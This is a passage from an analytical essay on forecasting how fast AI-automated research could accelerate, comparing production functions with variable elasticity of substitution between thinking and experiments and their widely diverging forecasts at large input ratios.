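So the forecast depends on how s changes along the way. Under constant returns, the output elasticities of the two inputs add up to one, and the odds s/(1−s) equal LF_L/(KF_K). Taking logarithms,

ln[s/(1−s)] = u − ln(F_K/F_L)

By the definition of σ, ln(F_K/F_L) rises by du/σ when u rises by du. The log-odds of s therefore change at the rate

d ln[s/(1−s)]/du = 1 − 1/σ = (σ−1)/σ = ρ

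With these two equations, a forecaster can start from today's s, add up ρ as the ratio changes to find s at every later ratio, and then add up s to find progress. If ρ is constant, the result is the CES formula.

Moysan and Senouci (2016), in *A note on 2-input neoclassical production functions*, prove that for every continuous path of positive values of σ, together with a starting level of output and a starting share, there is exactly one two-input production function with constant returns and diminishing marginal products. They state the result for capital's share, but swapping the labels gives the version for thinking. Production theory therefore allows σ to be 0.7 everywhere economists have looked and to take any other positive values elsewhere. Economists have proposed several specific functions in which σ varies, and the theorem covers all of them. It applies only to two inputs, and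 Moysan and Senouci describe the extension to three or more as beyond their means.

Suppose ρ is −0.4 until thinking has grown tenfold. Progress is then 2.4 times its present pace, and s has fallen from 0.5 to 0.28. At a millionfold, progress reaches 5.6 times its present pace if ρ stays at −0.4, 65 times if ρ becomes zero after the first tenfold increase (which keeps s at 0.28), and about 1,400 times if ρ rises to 0.2 instead. Suppose instead that ρ is zero for the first tenfold increase. Progress at a millionfold is then 1,000 times its present pace if ρ stays at zero, but only 17 times if ρ falls to −0.4. Changing ρ abruptly keeps the arithmetic simple, and smoothing the changes over a short stretch would barely alter the results.

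Within each of these families, the functions are identical up to a tenfold increase, so even perfect data from that range could not distinguish them. This problem differs from the measurement error in the last section's regressions, which more firms or cleaner price variation could reduce.

Even so, data from nearby ratios are more valuable than data from an equally wide range further out. If ρ is −0.4 during the first tenfold increase and zero afterwards, progress at a millionfold falls from 1,000 to 65, compared with 774 if ρ is −0.4 only during the last tenfold increase. The first drop is larger because an early fall in s slows growth over the whole remaining distance. So an estimate of σ near today's ratio informs the forecast, but it doesn't establish σ over the remaining five orders of magnitude.

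The log-odds equation can also be used to check σ over a wide range of input ratios, if the historical record contains one. The commenter who invented Bob estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had varied by about eight orders of magnitude over 13 years, and the human labour in frontier AI research by three or four. Compute per researcher would then have risen by four or five orders of magnitude. With ρ = −0.4 and no change in the relative efficiency of the two inputs, laboratories' spending on compute relative to researchers should have fallen to between a fortieth and a hundredth of its earlier level. The commenter thought compute's share of budgets had clearly not declined.

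Forethought's author accepted this as evidence that ρ is above −0.2 in the simple version of the model. He thought the evidence was weaker if the true input is experiments near the scale of the largest models, because the number of those per researcher has changed much less. Like Whitfill and Wu's data on research compute, the check covers only ratios at which compute, rather than thinking, became abundant.

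### Complements without a ceiling

Once σ can vary, a σ below one no longer guarantees a ceiling. If σ stays below some fixed number less than one, such as 0.95, there is still a ceiling, because each further tenfold increase in thinking cuts the odds s/(1−s) by at least a fixed proportion, which makes the sum of s over the whole path finite. If σ is below one at every ratio but approaches one as thinking grows, whether there is a ceiling depends on how quickly it approaches.

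Suppose that at large ratios

ρ(u) = −c/u

for some positive number c. The elasticity is then u/(u+c), which is always below one. Integrating −c/u gives −c × ln u, so the odds s/(1−s) shrink in proportion to u^(−c), and once s is small it shrinks at nearly the same rate. Progress is bounded only if the integral of u^(−c) out to infinity is finite, which requires c to be greater than one. If c is exactly one, progress grows without limit, but only as a power of the logarithm of L. If c is less than one, it grows faster than that, though still more slowly than any fixed power of L.

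Such a path can agree with a typical estimate for factories. Suppose ρ stays at −0.434, which makes σ about 0.70, until thinking has grown tenfold, and then follows −1/u. The elasticity rises to 0.82 at a hundredfold and 0.93 at a millionfold. The pace of progress reaches 8.8 times its present level at a millionfold and about 15 times at a trillionfold, and it never stops growing. If σ had stayed at 0.70, the pace would have levelled off at 4.9 times its present level.

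Whether a ceiling exists can matter less than it seems for a forecast at a millionfold increase. The path without a ceiling gives 8.8 there, while the CES function with ρ = −0.2, which has one, gives 24.

Moysan and Senouci give a mirror image of this case, in which (σ−1)/σ equals 1/ln k, where k is capital per worker. The elasticity falls towards one from above, yet capital's share approaches one. In another of their examples, σ keeps swinging between two-thirds and two however large k becomes, but capital's share settles at a constant between zero and one. So we may not be able to tell what happens to the share even if we know σ's limit, or that it has none. They also show that output can be bounded only if the growing input's share falls to zero. This condition is not sufficient, because in the case with c = 1 the share falls to zero and output still grows without limit.

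### What follows without any formula

If nearby data cannot reveal the path of σ, we can ask what they establish about a millionfold increase under weaker assumptions. The economist Charles Manski pioneered this approach, known as partial identification. The researcher reports the full range of answers consistent with the data and a few assumptions, instead of choosing a formula that produces one answer. In *Monotone Treatment Response* (1997), Manski asked what can be learned about a response assumed only to be increasing, or increasing and concave, and named production as one application.

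For research, "increasing" means that more thinking never slows progress. "Concave" means that, with experiments fixed, each extra unit of thinking adds no more than the one before. Suppose a laboratory has observed its progress only at L = 2, where it was 1.41. Progress at a millionfold must be at least 1.41, because it cannot fall. For the upper limit, Okumura and Usui (2014), in *Concave-monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection*, give Manski's rule of extending a straight line from the origin through the observed point. At a millionfold, the line reaches about 707,000.

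More data bring the upper limit down. If the laboratory also knows that progress was 1 at L = 1, it can draw the line through its two observations, which reaches about 414,000. Now let it know the entire curve from L = 1 to L = 2 without error, and suppose the curve is Cobb–Douglas, Y = √L. The steepest path that concavity allows continues in a straight line from the end of the data, with the slope the curve has there, 0.354. So

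upper limit = 1.41 + 0.354 × (1,000,000 − 2) ≈ 354,000

The lower limit is still 1.41. Both limits come from valid production functions with constant returns. In the function that gives the lower limit, thinking and experiments combine in fixed proportions once L exceeds 2, so further thinking adds nothing to output. In the one that gives the upper limit, they become perfect substitutes at that point. The Cobb–Douglas forecast of 1,000 lies between the two, and the data support it only if the laboratory has some other reason to expect the curve to continue in the same way.

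The range shrinks slowly as the data extend. For this curve, the upper limit divided by the lower limit is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1,000,000 / largest L in the data)

With data up to a tenfold increase, the limits are 3.2 and about 158,000. With data up to a thousandfold increase, they are 32 and about 15,800. To bring the limits within a factor of ten of each other, the laboratory would have to observe a 50,000-fold increase in thinking with the number of experiments held fixed, which would leave only a further twentyfold increase to forecast.

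Even these limits depend on assumptions that could fail. Concavity would fail if enough thinking made a new research method practical, and extra thinking then became more useful than before. Progress could then exceed the upper limit. Monotonicity would fail if adding researchers slowed the work because they got in each other's way. The limits also don't show which values between them are likely.

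Researchers who use such methods usually narrow the range by adding assumptions they can defend. In a study of how schooling affects wages, Okumura and Usui combined concavity with the assumption that, at any given level of schooling, people who choose more schooling would earn at least as much on average as those who choose less. Their upper estimates were only 14 to 28 percent of those from Manski's concavity assumption alone.

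A comparable step for AI research is to assume limits on ρ without assuming that it is constant. Suppose ρ always stays between −0.4 and 0.2. A higher ρ at any ratio raises s at all higher ratios, and so raises progress. The lowest and highest forecasts therefore come from holding ρ at −0.4 and at 0.2 throughout. Starting from α = 0.5, progress at a millionfold then lies between 5.6 and 42,000. Knowing for certain that ρ is zero up to L = 2 narrows this range only to between 7.9 and about 31,000. A much tighter forecast requires a reason to restrict ρ at ratios nobody has observed.

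## Production functions whose elasticity changes with the input ratio

Economists began publishing production functions with a variable σ within a decade of the 1961 paper that popularised CES. Each replaces the assumption that σ is constant with a rule for how σ changes with the input ratio. Such a rule can narrow a forecast for a millionfold increase in thinking if there is evidence for that rule over the others.

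### Revankar's straight line

The simplest rule makes σ a straight line in the input ratio. Revankar (1971), in *A class of variable elasticity of substitution production functions*, proposed it for capital and labour. With thinking L as the growing input and experiments K as the fixed one, the version with constant returns is

Y = A L^a (K + abL)^(1−a), which implies σ = 1 + b(L/K)

Here A sets the scale, a lies between zero and one, and b is the slope of the line. If b is zero, the function is Cobb–Douglas. If b is positive, σ is above one at every ratio and rises without limit as L/K grows, and output eventually grows in proportion to thinking. If b is negative, σ is close to one when thinking is scarce and falls to zero when L/K reaches −1/b. At that ratio extra thinking adds nothing to output, and beyond it the formula stops making sense because more thinking would reduce output.

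Take the laboratory from the last section, with progress at 1, an output elasticity of thinking of 0.5 and a σ of about 0.71. Revankar's function matches all three if b is −0.286:

Y = L^(7/12) × (1.2 − 0.2L)^(5/12)

Thinking becomes worthless after growing only 3.5-fold, when progress is 1.56 times its present pace.

But σ could just as well be linear in experiments per unit of thinking, K/L. The function is then

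Y = (1.2L − 0.2)^(5/12), with σ = 1 − 0.286/L

Economists call this the Stone–Geary form. It has the same output, output elasticity and σ today as the previous form. σ again stays below one, but here it rises towards one as thinking grows, so progress has no ceiling. A millionfold increase in thinking makes progress 341 times as fast as it is today. Inverting the input ratio, a seemingly notational choice, changes the forecast more than 200-fold.

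Sato and Hoffman had published a very similar function in 1968 and fitted it to the private non-farm economies of the United States (1909–60) and Japan (1930–60). According to a survey in *Variable Elasticity of Substitution and Economic Growth* (Karagiannis, Palivos and Papageorgiou, 2005), Sato and Hoffman judged the function more realistic than CES but gave no formal test.

### A test with one extra coefficient

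Lu and Fletcher, also in 1968, offered a direct test. They took the regression that had led to CES, of output per worker on the wage, and added capital per worker (here K is capital and L is labour):

ln(Y/L) = constant + b ln w + c ln(K/L)

With constant returns and workers who earn their marginal product, this implies

σ = b / (1 − c/s_K)

where s_K is capital's share of income. If c is zero, σ equals b everywhere, which is the CES case. An estimate of c that differs significantly from zero therefore rejects constant elasticity.

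The sign of c also determines whether output has a ceiling. Suppose b is 0.5, c is 0.1 and capital's share is 0.3, which makes σ 0.75. As capital per worker grows, capital's share falls, which raises σ. When the share reaches 0.2, σ reaches one and both stop changing. Output then keeps growing as the 0.2 power of capital. If c is −0.1 instead, σ and the share both fall to zero, and output has a ceiling.

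The tests gave mixed results. Karagiannis and colleagues report that Lu and Fletcher, using 1957 data, rejected CES in seven to nine of 17 American manufacturing industries, depending on how they measured capital and labour. Lovell, using 1958 data, rejected it in three of 17. He also rejected it in 16 industries that he followed from 1949 to 1963, but could not reject it for American manufacturing as a whole from 1947 to 1968.

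### The translog

The last section approximated the logarithm of output with a term in u, the logarithm of the input ratio, and a term in u². The translog function, which Christensen, Jorgenson and Lau published in 1973, treats an expression of this kind as the production function itself. For two inputs with constant returns, and experiments fixed at 1,

ln Y = s₀u + ½γu²

The output elasticity of thinking is then s = s₀ + γu. Economists can estimate the coefficients by ordinary regression and can add more inputs, giving each pair its own coefficient.

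The weakness is that s must stay between zero and one, but a straight line in u eventually leaves that range. For our laboratory, γ is −0.1, so progress peaks at 3.5 times its present pace when thinking has grown about 150-fold, then declines to 7 percent of its present pace at a millionfold. If σ were 1.25 today, γ would be 0.05, and thinking would begin to have increasing returns once it had grown about 7,700-fold. Beyond 22,000-fold, experiments would have a negative marginal product.

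Economists who use the translog mostly regard it as an approximation near the data. How far it can be trusted depends on the elasticities at the starting point. According to *A Comparison of the Performance of Flexible Functional Forms*, Caves and Christensen found in 1980 that the translog works better when the elasticities are close to one, while a rival form suits elasticities close to zero. Reister and Edmonds (1981) replaced CES with a translog in a simple model of an economy and found that the results differed substantially away from the starting point.

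The approximation can also matter within a dataset if the data cover a wide range. Duffy and Papageorgiou (2000), in *A Cross-Country Empirical Investigation of the Aggregate Production Function Specification*, studied 82 countries from 1960 to 1987, with average capital per worker ranging 400-fold, from about $220 in Ethiopia to $91,000 in Switzerland. Their estimate of σ was 2.3 when they fitted the CES function directly and 1.4 when they fitted its approximation in u and u², which is a two-input translog.

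The translog needs more coefficients as inputs are added. With four inputs and constant returns, it has six coefficients for curvature, while a CES function has one. *CRESH Production Functions* (Hanoch, 1971) presents an intermediate form. Its elasticities differ between pairs of inputs and change along an isoquant, but the ratios between these elasticities stay fixed, so one parameter per input is enough.

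### An elasticity for the elasticity

*Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions* (Growiec and Mućk, 2019) extends CES more systematically, using functions in which σ changes by ψ percent when another variable changes by one percent. It covers six choices of that variable, including the input ratio, the relative marginal product and the relative income share. The table shows three of the resulting rules, where x is thinking per experiment relative to today and σ₀ is today's σ, which we assume is below one.

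| Rule for σ | If ψ is positive, as thinking grows | If ψ is negative, as thinking grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + (σ₀ − 1)x^ψ | σ reaches zero at a finite ratio; ceiling | σ approaches one from below; no ceiling |
| σ₀ + ψ ln x | σ passes one and keeps rising; no ceiling | σ reaches zero at a finite ratio; ceiling |
| σ₀x^ψ | σ passes one and keeps rising; no ceiling | σ approaches zero; ceiling |

Revankar's function follows the first rule with ψ = 1, and its upside-down version follows the same rule with ψ = −1. Under the other two rules, inputs can be complements at some ratios and substitutes at others, which neither CES nor Revankar's function allows. Under all three rules, σ either only rises or only falls as the input ratio increases.

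### CES functions inside and beside one another

A modeller can also get a variable σ by putting one CES function inside another. Suppose thinking can stand in for experiments, perhaps through simulation or a fresh look at old results, but does so badly. Let the effective number of experiments be

E = 0.99K + 0.01L

and let E and L combine in an outer CES function with ρ of about −0.43 and a weight of 0.505 on E. This matches our laboratory's output, output elasticity and σ exactly. At present, thinking supplies 1 percent of the effective experiments. After a millionfold increase, it supplies the equivalent of 10,000 times today's experiments, and the bottleneck has gone.

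Nested functions can produce many paths for σ. Growiec and Mućk note that other economists have built growth models with two levels of CES in which σ rises, falls, or changes direction. The modeller chooses the nests before estimating anything, and each nest adds at least one parameter.

Antony (2010) proposed joining CES pieces with different elasticities end to end. The last section's examples, in which ρ changed abruptly after a tenfold increase, were of this type. Forecasters can estimate only the pieces that overlap the data, so they have to guess the piece that covers a millionfold increase.

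### Seven forecasts from one starting point

All the functions in the next table have the same output, output elasticity (0.5) and σ (0.71) at today's ratio. For the isoelastic function we use the second rule and let σ change by 0.1 with every tenfold increase in thinking.

| Function | Progress at 2 | At 10 | At 1,000 | At 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Revankar, σ linear in L/K | 1.37 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
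| Revankar, σ linear in K/L | 1.39 | 2.8 | 19 | 341 |
| Translog | 1.38 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.07 |
| Isoelastic, σ rising | 1.38 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 72 |
| Isoelastic, σ falling | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Nested CES | 1.38 | 2.5 | 40 | 37,000 |

(For the first Revankar function, the table assumes that thinking beyond the 3.5-fold limit sits idle.)

After a doubling, the highest and lowest figures differ by less than 2 percent. The nested function and the isoelastic function with rising σ are still within 1 percent of each other after a tenfold increase, but they differ about 500-fold after a millionfold increase. So a laboratory with excellent data up to a tenfold increase could know today's σ and whether it is rising or falling, and still not know which of these two forecasts to believe.

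### Does σ vary in practice?

There is reasonable evidence that σ differs between economies and over time. The evidence that it follows a particular rule is much weaker.

Duffy and Papageorgiou divided their 82 countries into four groups by capital per worker in 1960 and estimated σ for each group. The estimate was 0.83 in the 23 poorest countries, which had less than $1,000 of capital per worker, and 1.09 in the 21 richest, which had more than $10,000. They concluded that capital and labour become easier to substitute as countries develop.

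The estimates behind that conclusion are fragile. Each of the two elasticities differs from one only at the 10 percent significance level, although the gap between the groups is about 2.2 times its standard error if their errors are independent. The pattern also depends on adjusting labour for education, and Duffy and Papageorgiou chose the adjustment separately for each group. With unadjusted labour, σ is about 1.1 in the poorest group and 1.2 in the richest, and neither differs significantly from one. For one of the middle groups, the estimated weight on capital is 1.6, which is impossible, and Duffy and Papageorgiou advise against taking the middle groups too seriously.

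Karagiannis and colleagues fitted Revankar's function to the same countries to study growth. If b is positive, the marginal product of capital never falls below some minimum, so a country that saves enough can grow forever by accumulating capital alone. They estimated b at 0.00046, with a standard error of 0.00015, and rejected Cobb–Douglas. But Cobb–Douglas is Revankar's function with b = 0, so this does not test whether a constant σ other than 1 would fit. On the same data, Duffy and Papageorgiou's CES function has the same number of parameters and fits about equally well, slightly better with one measure of labour and slightly worse with the other.

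The estimate also gives strange results for the richest countries in the data. With capital measured in dollars per worker, as the data description indicates, σ is about 1.1 for Ethiopia and 29 for the United States. This implies that American workers receive less than 2 percent of national income, but they actually receive about two-thirds. The straight line for σ therefore fails even within the 400-fold range that the data cover.

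Growiec and Mućk used much more detailed data from one country, quarterly figures for American business outside housing from 1948 to 2013. They rejected a constant σ in all six versions of their function, usually at the 1 percent level. In the version they mildly prefer, σ rises with the ratio of capital to output, averages about 0.8, and declines from the 1980s onwards. Oberfield and Raval used a very different method, based on plant data, and their estimates for manufacturing also fell after 1987, which gives the decline some support.

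The speed and even the direction of the drift are far less certain. In the preferred version, ψ is 1.0, 2.7 or 2.9, depending on the estimation method. In the version with σ = σ₀ + ψ ln k, where k is capital per worker, ψ is 0.61 if Growiec and Mućk estimate all their equations together, but −2.5 if they estimate one equation alone. They think business cycles bias the single-equation estimate, and its sign reverses when they adjust labour for quality, so the positive estimate is more credible. Extrapolating with −2.5 brings σ to zero when capital per worker is 27 percent above its average, whereas with 0.61, σ reaches 2.2 after a tenfold increase and 9.2 after a millionfold increase.

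Both estimates come from a very narrow range of input ratios. Growiec and Mućk adjust the number of workers for labour's rising efficiency, and capital per worker measured this way varied by no more than about 40 percent over the 65 years. The more flexible functions also did not fit much better than CES. In four of the six versions, the squared errors for output were only about 1 percent smaller, and the two versions with a larger improvement fitted the other equations worse.

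It is also unclear whether the result implies a higher or lower σ for AI. If σ rises as capital becomes abundant relative to labour, it falls as labour becomes abundant relative to capital. In forecasts of AI takeoff, the abundant input is thinking, which corresponds to labour, so applying the American result literally would lower σ and tighten the bottleneck. A forecaster who took the result to mean that σ rises with the abundance of whichever input is growing faster would conclude the opposite.

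Energy economists care about a variable σ because clean energy may grow from a small share of supply to most of it. In *How constant is constant elasticity of substitution*, Jo and Miftakhova (2024) built a model in which σ between clean and dirty energy depends on the clean share. In their model, the resulting feedback strengthens the effect of clean energy innovation and speeds up the transition. This result does not establish how far σ will actually move at clean shares no economy has reached.

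Jo and Karydas (2024), in *Firm Heterogeneity, Industry Dynamics and Climate Policy*, describe how climate policy could raise the average σ by driving out the firms least able to switch fuels. But even today's σ is in dispute. In cross-country data, Malikov, Sun and Kumbhakar found it statistically above one in at most a third of industries or countries.

### The case for keeping σ constant

One good argument for CES is that economists already struggle to estimate its single substitution parameter, σ. In simulations for the doctoral thesis *Empirical Essays on the Elasticity of Substitution, Technical Change, and Economic Growth*, the usual CES estimates of σ were generally unreliable. Adding a second parameter for how σ changes with the input ratio requires much better data. To detect a change of 0.1 in σ between the two ends of a tenfold range of input ratios, the estimate at each end would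 need a standard error of about 0.035. The main estimates for AI laboratories had standard errors of 0.34 and 0.18. With such imprecise data, the second parameter would mostly fit noise or changes in technology that the model left out, and extrapolation would magnify the error.

Holding σ constant, as CES does, seems a sensible default when the sign of the drift can depend on the estimation method. But equal changes in σ in either direction have unequal effects on forecast progress. In the table, a rise in σ of 0.1 per tenfold increase takes the millionfold forecast from 5.6 to 72, while an equal fall takes it only to 3.3. The rise removes the ceiling on progress, while the fall can only reduce gains that a low ceiling already keeps modest. A forecaster who thought the two equally likely would expect progress of about 37 times its present pace on average. So if thinking and experiments are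 complements today, the CES forecast may be a fair middle guess, but it is probably too low as an average.

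## Deriving behaviour at extreme ratios from how production works

A forecaster who cannot identify the right production function from data could try to derive it from an account of how research works. Economists have derived production functions from the methods available to a producer and from the tasks that make up the work. They have also asked what must be true when an input becomes extremely scarce. Some of these derivations reach definite conclusions about extreme ratios, but each conclusion depends heavily on an assumption that is hard to check.

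### Choosing among methods

A research method needs a certain amount of thinking for each experiment, so a group that doubles only its thinking gets little more from that method. But the group can switch to a method that uses more thinking per experiment, so how well thinking replaces experiments depends on which other methods exist.

Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, applied this idea to capital and labour. Most estimates of σ are below one. Yet American income per person had grown at a steady rate for 125 years while equipment became cheaper, and in standard growth theory both can happen together only if production is Cobb–Douglas. Jones proposed that σ is below one while firms keep their present technique, and equal to one after they have had time to find techniques suited to the new mix. Suppose our laboratory's present method has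 a ρ of −0.4 and its thinking grows a hundredfold. Progress would then be 3.9 times as fast as now if the laboratory kept that method, and 10 times as fast if it found one suited to the new ratio.

Jones called the choice of a long-run elasticity of exactly one "somewhat arbitrary", but found a reason for it in Hendrik Houthakker's 1955–56 paper. Houthakker imagined many small producers, each with a limited capacity and a fixed recipe for combining capital and labour. If the recipes' input requirements follow a Pareto distribution, total output is Cobb–Douglas.

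In a Pareto distribution, the probability of exceeding a value falls as a fixed power of that value. Top incomes behave this way. Suppose we survey people's incomes and find someone who earns more than anyone so far. The chance that this person beats the old record by over 5 percent is the same whether the record was high or low. With heights, each new record tends to beat the last by less.

Houthakker's producers could not change their recipes. In Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, published in a journal the following year, a single producer chooses the best recipe for its inputs. For research, let method i yield a_i units of progress per unit of thinking and b_i per experiment, in fixed proportions:

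Y = min(a_i L, b_i K)

Suppose the laboratory knows N methods, and their values of a and b are independent draws from Pareto distributions with exponents p and q. A method gives progress above y only if a_i exceeds y/L and b_i exceeds y/K. The probability of both is proportional to

(y/L)^(−p) × (y/K)^(−q) = L^p K^q y^(−(p+q))

The best of N methods should be about as good as a one-in-N draw. Setting this probability equal to 1/N and solving for y gives

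Y ∝ N^(1/(p+q)) × L^(p/(p+q)) × K^(q/(p+q))

The resulting production function is Cobb–Douglas, even though no single technique allows any substitution between inputs. Jones also simulated a version in which each technique had a σ of 0.5. With an average of 500 techniques, output rose as the 0.325 power of capital per worker, close to the predicted 0.333.

If p and q are equal, a millionfold increase in thinking makes progress 1,000 times as fast. For this, the laboratory must find a method that yields 1,000 times as much progress per experiment as its present one. The new method can yield as little as a thousandth as much progress per hour of thought. Under the Pareto assumption, such methods are common enough to find.

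### A finite stock of methods

Even with Pareto distributions, any finite collection of methods includes one that makes the best use of experiments, and more thinking cannot raise progress above what that method gets from the experiments available. The Cobb–Douglas formula therefore holds only over a limited range of ratios.

We can estimate roughly how far the Cobb–Douglas range extends. A Pareto distribution has a lowest possible value, so we can measure a and b relative to their minimums. Once L/K reaches about N^(1/q), the laboratory has enough thinking for even the method that needs the most, and more thinking adds nothing. For a laboratory that starts at a ratio of one in these units, a millionfold increase stays within the range only if N is at least 10^(6q).

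According to Jones, studies of patent values and scientific productivity typically find Pareto exponents between 0.5 and 1.5. If q lies in that range, the laboratory needs between a thousand and a billion independent methods. He used higher exponents in his simulation because low ones imply that each new record exceeds the last by an implausibly large margin. Experiments here correspond to capital in his simulation, for which he used 2.5. With that value, the laboratory would need 10^15 methods.

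The simulation could not show this limit. With its exponents and 500 techniques, the Cobb–Douglas range spans only about a fortyfold change in the ratio, and Jones tested only ratios between the lowest and highest for which any technique was designed.

A laboratory with abundant thinking could use it to look for more methods, which would raise N. Forecasters disagree about how quickly AI systems could reorganise research in this way. If the laboratory has to test each new method with experiments before relying on it, experiments will limit the search for methods as they limit the research itself.

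### What a thinner tail does

Growiec (2008), in *Production functions and distributions of unit factor productivities*, showed that another distribution leads to CES instead. In a Weibull distribution, the probability of exceeding a value a is exp(−ca^w), for positive c and w, which eventually falls faster than any power of a. Growiec assumes that the producer chooses among techniques that are equally hard to find, in the sense that the probability of beating them on both counts is the same. If a and b have independent Weibull distributions with the same exponent w, these techniques lie on the curve

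c₁a^w + c₂b^w = constant

A method with fixed proportions wastes neither input when a = Y/L and b = Y/K. Putting these into the curve gives

Y = constant × [c₁L^(−w) + c₂K^(−w)]^(−1/w)

This is the CES function with ρ = −w. A Weibull exponent of 0.4 therefore gives σ = 0.71 and, for our laboratory, the same ceiling as before, 5.7 times the present pace. If each method also allows substitution within it, with a σ of 0.5, Growiec's formula gives an overall σ of 0.78 and a ceiling of about 11 times the present pace.

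The two distributions are hard to tell apart by looking only at methods close to the present one. Without more experiments, the laboratory needs 4 times as much thinking to double progress under the Pareto distribution and 5.2 times as much under the Weibull. Raising progress tenfold takes 100 times as much thinking under the Pareto, but no amount is enough under the Weibull. These results diverge because the distributions differ over methods that make far better use of experiments than today's, which nobody has yet found or needed.

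Some evidence supports Pareto distributions, but for quantities other than progress per experiment or per hour of thought. Jones cites a study of the value of German and American patents in which a Pareto distribution fits the most valuable patents well, but a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail, fits the whole range better.

He also relies on Samuel Kortum's theoretical result that growth driven by a search for better ideas can stay exponential only if the distribution those ideas are drawn from has a Pareto upper tail. With a thinner tail, growth eventually slows towards zero. Steady past growth is therefore some evidence for a Pareto tail, but only over the range already searched.

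Even a Pareto tail would not determine σ, because the derivation also assumes that a and b are independent. Growiec's *A new class of production functions and an argument against purely labor-augmenting technical change* drops that assumption. When the two Pareto exponents are equal and each method has fixed proportions, his equations make the inputs complements if a and b are positively correlated and can make them substitutes if a and b are negatively correlated. In the second case, methods that get a lot out of each experiment tend to use thinking wastefully, which matters little when thinking is abundant. Growiec says he has no empirical evidence on how a and b are related.

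### Dividing research into tasks

Another approach starts from the tasks that make up research. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which assumes a constant σ between tasks, contains an example of how σ can change with the input ratio.

AI systems can do a share m of research tasks, and only humans can do the rest. Let H be human labour and X be AI labour, measured as the number of human researchers it could replace on the tasks it can do. On those tasks, humans and AI systems are perfect substitutes. Different research tasks are complements, with σ below one, so the laboratory spreads its labour to keep any task from falling far behind.

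Suppose m is 0.9. While AI labour is scarce, it takes over some of the work in the 90 percent of tasks it can do, and people move to the other 10 percent. Every task gets the same amount of labour, and total research output is simply H + X. This continues until AI labour is nine times human labour. At that point, all the people are working on the human-only tasks, and nobody is left to move. Further AI labour adds only to tasks that already have plenty. In general, the switch comes when X/H reaches m/(1−m), and beyond it

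R = [m^(1/σ) X^ρ + (1−m)^(1/σ) H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where R is research output and ρ is again (σ−1)/σ. This is CES, with a ceiling of H/(1−m)^(1/(1−σ)).

The next table uses Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61 and measures output relative to what the human researchers would produce alone.

| AI labour relative to human labour | Output, m = 0.9 | Output if perfect substitution continued |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
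| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 18 | 18.4 | 19 |
| 100 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 207 | 1,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 363 | 1,000,001 |

A laboratory that kept perfect records up to a ninefold increase in AI labour would find that humans and AI systems were perfect substitutes. This would be true throughout its data, but a forecast based on it for a millionfold increase would be about 2,750 times too high. The laboratory also couldn't detect the switch from a kink in the curve, because there is none. One more unit of AI labour adds almost exactly one unit of output on both sides of the switch, and even after AI labour doubles again, output is only 3 percent below the straight-line extrapolation.

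Output depends heavily on m, the share of tasks that AI systems can do. If m is 0.5, perfect substitution ends when AI labour equals human labour, and output can never exceed 5.9 times its starting level. If m is 0.99, perfect substitution lasts until AI labour is 99 times human labour, and output reaches about 92,000 times its starting level when AI labour is a million times human labour.

Theory can also produce the opposite order. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which firms can use capital as equipment or as robots that do the work of labour. While labour is cheap, firms build no robots and output is Cobb–Douglas. Once capital per worker passes a threshold, firms start building robots, and capital and labour become perfect substitutes at the margin.

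In our laboratory, this would mean that thinking can replace experiments, but at a poor rate. If one unit of thinking replaces a thousandth of a unit of experimentation, the laboratory starts substituting thinking for experiments once thinking has grown a thousandfold. When thinking has grown a millionfold, progress is about 15,800 times its present pace, compared with 1,000 times under Cobb–Douglas. This matches the upper limit that concavity alone would allow after a thousandfold increase.

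So one model goes from substitutes to complements, and the other from Cobb–Douglas to substitutes. To choose between them for a given kind of research, a forecaster needs to know which tasks AI systems will never be able to do, or how inefficiently thinking can replace the scarce input.

### Why σ seems not to matter in the simulations

As AI systems improve, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks, which raises the ceiling. Tadepalli asks whether this happens fast enough for a software intelligence explosion if the number of human researchers stays fixed. In his model, an explosion requires AI systems to become more efficient at tasks they can already do and the human-only share to shrink, each fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

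He expresses each condition as a ratio that must exceed one. In his baseline, the ratio is 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of 200,000 random draws of the model's six inputs. He cautions that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence.

He then estimates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove, on average, 45 percent of the variance in the outcome, while knowing σ exactly would remove only 2 percent. The small figure for σ does not mean that substitution hardly matters.

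The figure is low partly because he chose a yes-or-no outcome about the long run. A low σ makes the capability condition harder to meet, but the baseline ratio would be about 1.35 even with σ at zero, so changing σ rarely changes the answer. But σ does affect how much research a laboratory can do along the way. With 90 percent of tasks automated, the ceiling is 10 times human output if σ is zero and about 760,000 times if σ is 0.83, the top of his range.

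The index also cannot measure uncertainty about the model itself, because it divides the variation in the results only among the inputs that vary from draw to draw. Every draw uses the same formula, in which σ is the same between all tasks and at all ratios, and σ never reaches one. A σ that changed with the input ratio could change the results greatly, but no draw includes that possibility, so it adds nothing to the variance. Tadepalli could include it by drawing the formula at random too, but he would first need to assign each formula a probability, and the index would depend on those probabilities.

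The value of 0.61 doesn't come from AI research either. Tadepalli took it from GATE, a model of AI and the economy by the research organisation Epoch AI, and says no estimate exists for the σ he needs. Similar models use 0.5 and 0.67, based on estimates for capital and labour.

His capability condition also relies on a Pareto tail, in this case for the length of tasks. He uses METR's measurements of how long skilled people take to complete software and research tasks, and assumes that AI systems master the shorter ones first. With his baseline exponent of 1.31, each doubling of the longest task they can do automates 60 percent of the remaining human work. That exponent comes from the 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Fitting the tasks longer than one hour gives an exponent of 0.52, so each doubling automates only 30 percent. As with research methods, the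 forecast depends on a part of the distribution with little data.

Finally, the compute in this model runs AI researchers, and Tadepalli stresses that it leaves out compute for experiments. The model's ceiling comes from tasks that only humans can do, so a laboratory that automated all its thinking would escape the ceiling but could still be waiting for experimental results. The early stretch of perfect substitution also would not carry over to experiments. It occurs because people can move to other tasks when AI systems take over theirs, whereas experiments cannot replace people in interpreting results.

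### Assumptions about the limits

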